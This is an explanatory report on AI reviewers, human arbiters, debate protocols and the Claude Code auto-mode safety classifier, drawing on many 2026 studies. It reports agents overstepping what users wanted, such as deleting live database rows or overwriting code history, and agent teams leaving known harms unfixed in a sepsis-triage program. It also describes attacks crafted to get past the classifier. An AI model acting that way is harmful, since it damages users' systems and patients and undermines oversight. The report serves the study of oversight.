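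Using a different model for the second review can help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different one. Song also could not verify all the records of the Claude reviews.

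### When no agent owns the result

The reviewers described so far at least looked for faults, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team often don't. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that ran on the same Claude model.

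The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share they caught was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two other models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't infer how a team will behave on a new task from the good behaviour of a single agent, or of a team on another task.

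Having agents review each other did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another's work, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat partly closed the gap for some models. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data or to fix a harm they had noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. The researchers call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, because agents kept to their assigned parts and none took charge of the whole.

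Making one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, helped more. A safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, helped only modestly and inconsistently on its own. The two together worked most reliably and brought teams close to the single agent's level with nearly every model. The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour.

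The safety lead was an AI agent, so repairing this failure did not require a person. But the lead could not settle how many missed cases of sepsis a hospital should accept to save money. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard, which lets them compare teams but does not show that the choice was right.

### Who verifies the verifier?

According to the regress argument, AI review can never be enough. An AI system can make mistakes, so something has to check its work. If the checker is another AI system, it can make mistakes too, so its verdict also needs checking, and so on without end unless a person makes the final judgment.

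If an AI reviewer's verdict needs checking because the reviewer can make mistakes, so does a person's. People also make mistakes, possibly more than an AI reviewer does. A person's authority can end the review without making her verdict correct.

A check can also be useful without being perfect. If each new reviewer independently caught 80% of the remaining faults, the shop's fault rate would fall from 5% to 1%, then to 0.2% and 0.04%. The shop could stop once another reviewer cost more than the faults it would prevent. Correlated errors limit this improvement. If 0.5% of changes contain a fault that none of the available models can recognise, adding reviewers will never bring the rate below 0.5%, and their unanimous approval will make those changes look safe.

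AI reviewers can check each other better by bringing in new evidence. Jin and colleagues first had a model solve the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, but in 79% of cases where that answer was wrong, the model made the same or a compatible mistake. They then turned the difference between the proposed answer and a rival into a specific question about the image, and used the observation to decide between them. This withdrew 24% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12% of the correct ones. The improvement was modest, but the check did help separate wrong answers from right ones.

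The simplest way to get new evidence about code is to run it, but the best reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. A company can also plant known faults, as Song did, and count how many get through the whole chain undetected. This measures the conditional catch rate directly if the planted faults resemble real ones. If the same models choose the faults, they may leave out the kinds they cannot detect.

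### When a program can settle correctness

In some work, a mechanical check can replace the reviewer's opinion. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows under fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid step even if the same model wrote and reviewed the proof. People still have to trust the checker, but they can inspect one fixed program far more thoroughly than they can inspect every proof it receives.

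A complete test does the same for a program with few possible inputs. If a function takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255, a computer can try all 65,536 combinations. Most test suites cover only a sample of what could happen. Shen and colleagues report that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the changes that had passed the benchmark's standard tests.

Even a perfect check only compares the work with a specification, a statement of what the work should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A more realistic example is *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), which models how courts might enforce promises to maintain human oversight of AI. Lean, a proof checker, has checked the core of the mathematics, but Bauer set the model's inputs to fit legal sources and does not claim to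 have estimated them from data. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that courts behave as Bauer assumes.

The shop could have had the same problem. A proof could have shown that every retry carried the same label as the original payment, and customers would still have paid twice, because nobody had put the bank's one-day limit on labels in the specification.

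It can even be unclear whether a reviewer has made a mistake. For 32 of the 55 faulty Django changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the advantage of high effort over low was no longer statistically clear for any of the three models. Another copy of Opus 5.5 made these judgments, and Shen and colleagues say a person should redo them. Stricter tests cannot settle whether a reviewer made a mistake, because that depends on what the people who requested the change meant.

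### What more AI review can fix

More AI review can catch slips that a closer look would reveal, faults that a different model or a test run would expose, and problems that no agent was assigned to find. It makes sense to choose the next reviewer by its conditional catch rate, the share of errors it catches among those that earlier reviewers missed. That rate may be close to zero for another copy of the previous reviewer. When a program can check the work completely, a person who rereads each result adds almost nothing to its correctness.

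More reviewers of the same kind cannot catch faults that all the available models miss, or supply a fact that none of them has, such as the bank's one-day limit. AI reviewers can point out that a request is ambiguous or that two goals conflict, and can recommend an answer. But the shop's owner still has to decide whether to risk charging a customer twice to save a sale, and a hospital has to decide what it will spend to avoid missing a case of sepsis. The owner and the hospital can often make these decisions once, in the specification, before any agent starts work. A person at the end of the chain improves accuracy only if she knows or notices something that the AI reviewers do not.

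## How should disagreements between AI reviewers be put to a person?

A person who could notice what the AI reviewers miss still needs to see the right cases in a form she can judge. This is harder when she knows less about the subject than the AI systems do, as the payments engineer would if an agent rewrote the shop's encryption. A case can be brought to her in four main ways: an AI reviewer reports low confidence, two reviewers disagree, one writes a critique, or two argue opposite sides in front of her. All four can miss a mistake that every AI system makes.

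### Escalation on low confidence

An AI reviewer gives a verdict and states its confidence. The team chooses a threshold by comparing past confidence with past results, then sends a person every verdict with confidence below it. This method misses cases where the reviewer is confident but wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such routing adds. GPT-5-mini and people without special expertise answered questions on subjects ranging from graduate science to deceptive AI assistants. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the human raters 49.9%. The best routing rules, which also used the raters' own confidence, scored 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance.

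People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have scored about 78%. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the three sets about deception it didn't help at all, because a wrong answer was about as likely as a right one to have the higher confidence. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger reviewer working with a specialist might do better.

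A team could also route cases by type. In one of the deception sets, people caught attempts at social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards in a small set of conversations, so a team should test it on new cases before relying on it.

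### Escalation on disagreement

A system can have two AI reviewers judge the same change separately and send it to a person if their verdicts differ. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise keeps only the test questions on which two expert models gave different answers. This method can catch one reviewer's confident error if the other reviewer does not share it.

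Showing a person only the disagreements misses every case in which the reviewers agree and are wrong. Each reviewer misses 100 of the shop's 500 faulty changes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 20 faults and they disagree about 160. If they share 70 misses, they disagree about only 60. A person who judged every disagreement perfectly would let 20 faults through in the first case and 70 in the second, and she would have less work in the second case. A short queue may therefore mean that the code is good, or that the reviewers make too many of the same mistakes.

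Letting the reviewers talk first can also hide disagreements. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. During discussion, minority members changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different models.

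If the engineer hears only about disagreements that remain after the reviewers discuss them, she may never learn that one reviewer abandoned a correct verdict. Escalating any disagreement between the separate verdicts they gave before the discussion is safer.

### Written critique

In this method, one AI system looks for a flaw in another's work and describes it, and the person reads the work alongside the criticism. This narrows her question from whether the whole change is sound to whether a retry can charge a customer twice, as the AI reviewer at the shop suggested.

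A critique doesn't help a person find a flaw that the critic overlooked. The shop's reviewer did not mention that the bank discards its labels after a day, so the engineer had nothing to check. The person may also be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so a plausible but mistaken criticism could lead her to reject good work. She might then want a criticism of the criticism, and perhaps a reply to that. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends this exchange into a full debate.

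### Two AIs argue and a person judges

Irving and colleagues proposed a way to train AI in which two systems receive a question and each states an answer. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win. A company could use the same format to settle a dispute between AI reviewers.

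Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the traveller can check, so she doesn't have to compare everything about the two places. A debater that fails to defend a challenged point loses, even if its other points were good.

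Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the person with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. Given a solution to check, it can settle problems in NP, such as a large sudoku, whose solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

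A claim q is true if the debater defending it can make an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), the defender has an answer x₂, and so on, with the judge H accepting the claim at the end. In symbols, this is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576. The judge has no time to count them. Alice must also state how many fall in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a false one. Alice divides that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob picks a false half every round, the judge can catch a false total with only some addition and one easy test.

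Real debaters are not perfect, and Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. Debate also needs an opponent who can find the false half. The rules allow both systems to give the same answer. If that answer is wrong and neither system can see why, the person hears no objection. Rewarding each system for exposing the other's mistakes should make such cases rarer, but it cannot rule them out.

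### Arguments too long to check

The judge's work in the prime-number debate is short because the debaters have already done the long computation. Alice needs the true count for any range that Bob might pick. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) object in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory lets the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. They design debates that an honest system can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

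A dishonest debater can also gain an advantage by building a long chain of plausible steps with a mistake somewhere in it. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in a 2020 post. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. The person then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection.

Even when a debate ends at one small step, the person may not understand that step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages, in which one side claims that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. The debate may narrow this to a single inference that still uses concepts the person has never met. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who says that a question would take too long to settle and can defend that claim. In code review, knowing this would be useful because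 the engineer could refuse the change or ask for a simpler one.

### What happened with human judges

According to Carro and colleagues, short debates did not make judges more accurate on a reading comprehension test in the first experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later got better results with the same test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked 21 people questions about science-fiction stories that the participants could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the text, argued for a right and a wrong answer, and a tool marked the quotations that came from the story. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after questioning a single AI advocate or reading its argument, compared with 60% without help. They had ample time, with four weeks each for a final batch of 47 questions.

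These judges lacked information that the debaters could quote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate has often done well under this condition, with smaller gains in tests on mathematics, coding and logic. It also warns that comparing debate with a single advocate can overstate debate's benefit, because experimenters often force the advocate to defend an answer it would not have chosen. In practice, an AI reviewer would normally defend its own verdict.

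Later experiments used topics the judges already had beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single advocate's argument.

Carro and colleagues tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, limited to three turns of at most 100 words each. Among the 92 judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among another 80 who questioned a single advocate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was also only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

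Several AI judges in the same study scored between 84% and 93% before they read any debate, probably because they already knew many of the facts. The debate made the human judges more accurate, but a company that wanted only accuracy on these questions would not have chosen them as arbiters. Combining the votes of three people, weighted by confidence, helped somewhat and gave the right answer 65.3% of the time after the debate, but letting people discuss the question added nothing.

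The way a debater argues can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using one. To prevent skimming, the researchers kept each turn on the screen for a minimum time and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute.

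Liu and colleagues selected debates in which the device had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary arguments may have a smaller effect. They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap.

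In the experiments by Khan, Carro and Liu and their colleagues, one debater always defended the right answer, so the experiments didn't test how well people judge a debate when both AI systems are wrong. An engineer who reads a debate about her shop's code has no guarantee that either side is right.

### When people see the machine's answer

People may follow an AI system's answer even when they are there to correct it. Xu and colleagues looked at 122 questions that GPT-5-mini answered with low confidence, 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Some people answered without help, while others first saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

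Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points (from 43.5% to 60.9%) when the model was right and by 5.3 points (from 19.3% to 24.6%) when it was wrong. The smaller gain was not statistically significant. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The help mostly made people agree with correct answers, although an arbiter is most useful when the answer is wrong. However, a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the two gains just short of statistical significance.

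Xu and colleagues also tried delegating subtasks. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and asked a person about those on which its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers. Delegation showed no such asymmetry, but it did not significantly help in either group. Accuracy changed by −7.7 points where the model was right and by +1.2 points where it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people relied on the model less because they did not see its answers, yet they also describe the screen as displaying an AI answer for each subtask.

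Delegation failed completely on the questions about deception. The model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and none of them was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An arbiter who answers only the questions an AI system selects can miss a problem that those questions don't cover.

Explanations may not help people spot a wrong answer either. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. A neutral explanation made people follow the prediction more often than the prediction alone did, but it did not make them more accurate.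 In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they slowed people down.

### What to show first

None of these experiments compared showing the AI's verdict before a person's first judgment with showing it afterward, but they do give reasons to hold some things back. The engineer should start with the original request, the change itself, the test results and a neutral statement of the disputed point. If two reviewers disagree about the payment labels, she could receive the code, the bank's documentation and the question "Can a customer pay twice?" She should not yet see the reviewers' verdicts, confidence or arguments, or how many reviewers are on each side. A count of five to one is especially misleading when the five tend to make the same mistakes.

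Once the person has recorded an answer and how sure she is, she should see the best case for each side. The two cases should be in plain language and of similar length, and the system should vary which comes first. Each factual claim should link to something she can check, like the marked quotations Khan's judges had. In Liu's experiment, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may have been more careful readers, but showing everyone the evidence takes little effort.

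A first judgment lets the team see how the AI's arguments change her decisions. After Carro's debates, 21% of judges had moved from a wrong answer to a right one and 4% from right to wrong. A company could keep the same count for disputes whose outcome it later learns, and change the format if the arguments mislead its reviewers more often than they correct them. A first judgment does not protect her by itself, though. The people who questioned a single advocate in Carro's experiment had also recorded one, and they still became more confident without becoming more accurate.

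For a very long change, the person arbitrating may have no useful opinion until an AI reviewer points her to the right place. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they cut the work of checking, for example by directing people to one part of a long text. The system can show her the location first and the AI reviewer's verdict later.

She should also be free to reject both sides or to say that she can't decide. When Khan and colleagues excluded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those answers were right. The experiments offered only two answers, but a real dispute may have a third answer. For example, the reviewers may argue about how long a payment label should last, and the engineer may decide that the shop should ask the customer before it tries the card again.

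## How well do people catch what AI reviewers miss?

Even when a case is well presented, the human reviewer still has to find the errors that the AI reviewers missed. The share they find, called the conditional catch rate, works out to about 5% in a large study of permission requests from a coding agent and about 67% in a smaller study of clinicians reading knee scans.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

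Claude Code used to ask for the user's permission before it ran a command. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans, so a classifier decides instead and the user sees far fewer requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

For the main experiment, a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing harmful could run, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%).

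The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5.2%). Adding a person after the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. A classifier placed after the testers would have caught 800 of the 910 commands they approved, or 88%.

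The human rate is low mainly because the testers seldom refused anything. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2% of the 116 it allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, and the testers and classifier together would still have caught only 90.5%. With so few catches, the 5.2% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but the commands that the classifier allowed seem to have been harder for people too.

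Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

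Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. The month before the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the study, he interviewed Anthropic's Cat Wu and a colleague of hers on stage. Wu promised to publish evaluations soon and said the main risks were already "far lower than the average human reviewer". The commercial motive doesn't make the figures wrong, but Anthropic chose the commands and the comparison.

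The testers were also working in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. A developer protecting her own customer database would probably refuse more commands. The 5% also combines two separate tests, because no machine had checked the commands the testers saw. A person who knows that a classifier has approved a command might look at it less carefully. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier's 116 misses could be repeats of the same handful, which would make the 5% even less certain.

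### Permission requests and plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a low rejection rate might be correct. But many users have stopped reviewing some actions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

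The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen. But this is not a catch rate, because users may also reject a plan when they have changed their minds or want something smaller. Plans also probably deserve rejection more often than single commands do.

Permission requests may interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each time she has to predict what a command will do. When she reviews a plan, she judges whether the proposed work is what she wants, which she knows better than any classifier. If the payments engineer at the online shop had seen a plan for the payment labels, she might have asked how long the bank keeps them. Human attention seems more useful at that stage than on the hundredth command, though approving a good plan offers no protection if the agent later departs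 from it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

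This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode leads to a flag. Even in manual mode, one of the user's own rules may have let the harmful command through without a person seeing it. The data make it hard to argue that manual approval, as people practise it, is safer, but they don't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

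### When errors become rare

A good AI reviewer makes the job harder for the person who reviews after it, because it removes most of the errors that person could have found. If AI agents produce 10,000 changes and 500 are faulty, an engineer who reads them all finds a fault in one change out of 20. Once an AI reviewer has stopped 400 of the faulty changes, 100 remain among 9,600, or one in 96. If a second AI reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, stops another 80, the engineer has to find 20 faults among 9,520 changes, or one in 476.

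Psychologists have studied how people search for things this rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

Rarity seems to make professionals miss more at work as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the cases were added slowly enough that cancer made up only about 1% of everything the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases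 were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see.

A person can miss a target because she can't distinguish it from everything else, or because she wants more evidence before she reports it. Signal detection theory separates the two with a pair of measures:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

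H is the share of targets she reports, and F is the share of target-free images in which she wrongly reports one. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher c means she is more inclined to answer that no target is present.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, which rarely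 happens in real screening.

The radiologists' results only partly fit this pattern. By a rough calculation from the published rates, their criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, but their sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

A cautious criterion is usually reasonable. An engineer who has read 400 correct changes in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and to want strong evidence before delaying it. But that expectation also makes her more likely to dismiss a faint sign of trouble in a change that would charge customers twice.

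Her mind may also have wandered. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the researchers accounted for the answers, how common the target was often added little to their predictions of who would miss it. They don't claim that mind wandering explains everything, because the evidence for some of their models was close and two decades of other research point to a direct effect of rarity.

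A second look should help if lapses cause many of the misses. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets in a simple search. These misses are largely random, and someone who misses a target once is about as likely as before to find it the next time. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they fix many of their hasty mistakes if they can change their answers. A team could therefore delay each merge for a few minutes after approval, so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval. This wouldn't work for a command that deletes a database as soon as the reviewer approves it.

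But most attempts to remove the effect have failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one series of experiments tested seven changes, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also caused more false alarms.

The overall error rate can also hide how rare a particular kind of error is. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The payments engineer may see ordinary bugs every week and an expiring payment label once in her career.

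All of these experiments used visual searches, while code review also requires a person to reason about what a program will do, so the effect may differ in size. But a code reviewer who expects to find nothing can also stop reading early.

### When the machine has already answered

The final arbiter usually knows, or can guess, that the AI reviewers found nothing wrong. Bauer cites a medical experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) that measured how such knowledge affects people. Each of 40 clinicians checked 200 MRI scans for torn knee ligaments, reading every scan once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without it.

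The clinicians made 290 errors when they had the AI's help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. Bauer interprets this as a failure of the EU AI Act's provision on automation bias, which expects the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain alert to that bias.

The 45.5% looks worse on its own than it should, because automation bias accounts for a large share of a small number of errors. The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 9.1% of the 8,000 readings. The clinicians were still right in 67% of those cases when they could see its diagnosis, compared with 77% when they could not.

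They also rejected very few of the AI's correct diagnoses. The AI alone would have been right 90.9% of the time, and human review removed more than half of its errors. In Anthropic's study, human review would have removed about one in twenty errors.

Several differences could explain why the clinicians did so much better than the testers. They had relevant training, they had nothing else to do during the test, and the AI was wrong often enough to keep them wary. The researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes and displayed its confidence with each diagnosis. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, though, and two of the researchers worked for a company that develops medical AI. A more accurate system would leave fewer errors to find, and they might be harder to spot.

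The clinicians were poor judges of their own susceptibility. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Clinicians without training in sports medicine were more easily swayed than the specialists, though the AI swayed some specialists too.

Experience did not protect radiologists from being misled in breast screening either. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell sharply among both beginners and experts, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

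Explanations offer little protection against AI errors. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. A systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine points when its predictions came with explanations. An ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

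Experiments like these deliberately include many wrong suggestions, so they overstate how often a good AI system would mislead people. But wrong suggestions are the ones that matter most for a final arbiter.

### What people still catch

People do catch errors that good AI reviewers miss. The best AI reviewer in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had found before merging. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer caught an agent's harmful contribution to an open-source project and rejected it.

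Individual cases like the last one show that a person can catch what AI reviewers miss, but not how often this happens. Missed problems also tend to stay hidden until they cause harm, so a collection of successes would make human review look better than it is.

An earlier Anthropic test is more useful because it shows why a classifier fails. Anthropic ran its Claude Code classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. Employees had refused some of these actions at the time, and Anthropic identified others afterwards. The classifier let through 17% of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request may not mean to let it overwrite the code's history.

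Users have an advantage over a classifier because they know what they meant to do. A user who could not explain half of the commands on her screen might still know that she never wanted anything deleted. The 1,053 testers had little of this advantage, because they had no project of their own and the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user intended. The experiment therefore tested people on the part of the job that best suits a classifier, and mostly left out the part that depends on knowing what the user wanted.

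People can also look for a classifier's weaknesses before it fails. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. On other attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Unlike a tester's refusal of a single command, this work changed how the classifier treats every later command of the same kind.

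When Anthropic first described auto mode, it said that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but this advice can still be sound if people check more carefully when they see few requests and have something to lose. The August experiment did not test people under those conditions.

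## What does speed pressure do to human judgment?

Speed pressure is anything that shortens the time a reviewer has or feels free to take. Her manager may give her less time for each case. She may have enough time for each case but face hundreds in a row. Or her employer may lose business to faster competitors whenever she stops to look closely.

The best evidence is on the effects of having less time per case. Economists have followed thousands of patent examiners through their careers, and researchers have put pathologists on a timer. For long runs of cases, the main evidence is Anthropic's finding that catch rates fell over a session, along with one small study of programmers. Competition is the hardest of these pressures to study, and none of the experiments here gave the reviewer a rival.

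### Patent examiners with half the time

An examiner at the US Patent Office decides whether an invention is new, and enough of an advance on what came before, to deserve a patent. She reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications, writes to the applicant with any objections and considers the reply. This takes 19 hours on average. The office sets an expected number of hours for each application, and when it promotes her to a higher pay grade, it cuts that number by 10 to 15%. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14.

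In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these promotions to measure the effect of giving examiners less time. Their working paper, which a journal published in 2017, covers 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so the result does not depend on whether lenient people win more promotions. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners did not simply receive better inventions.

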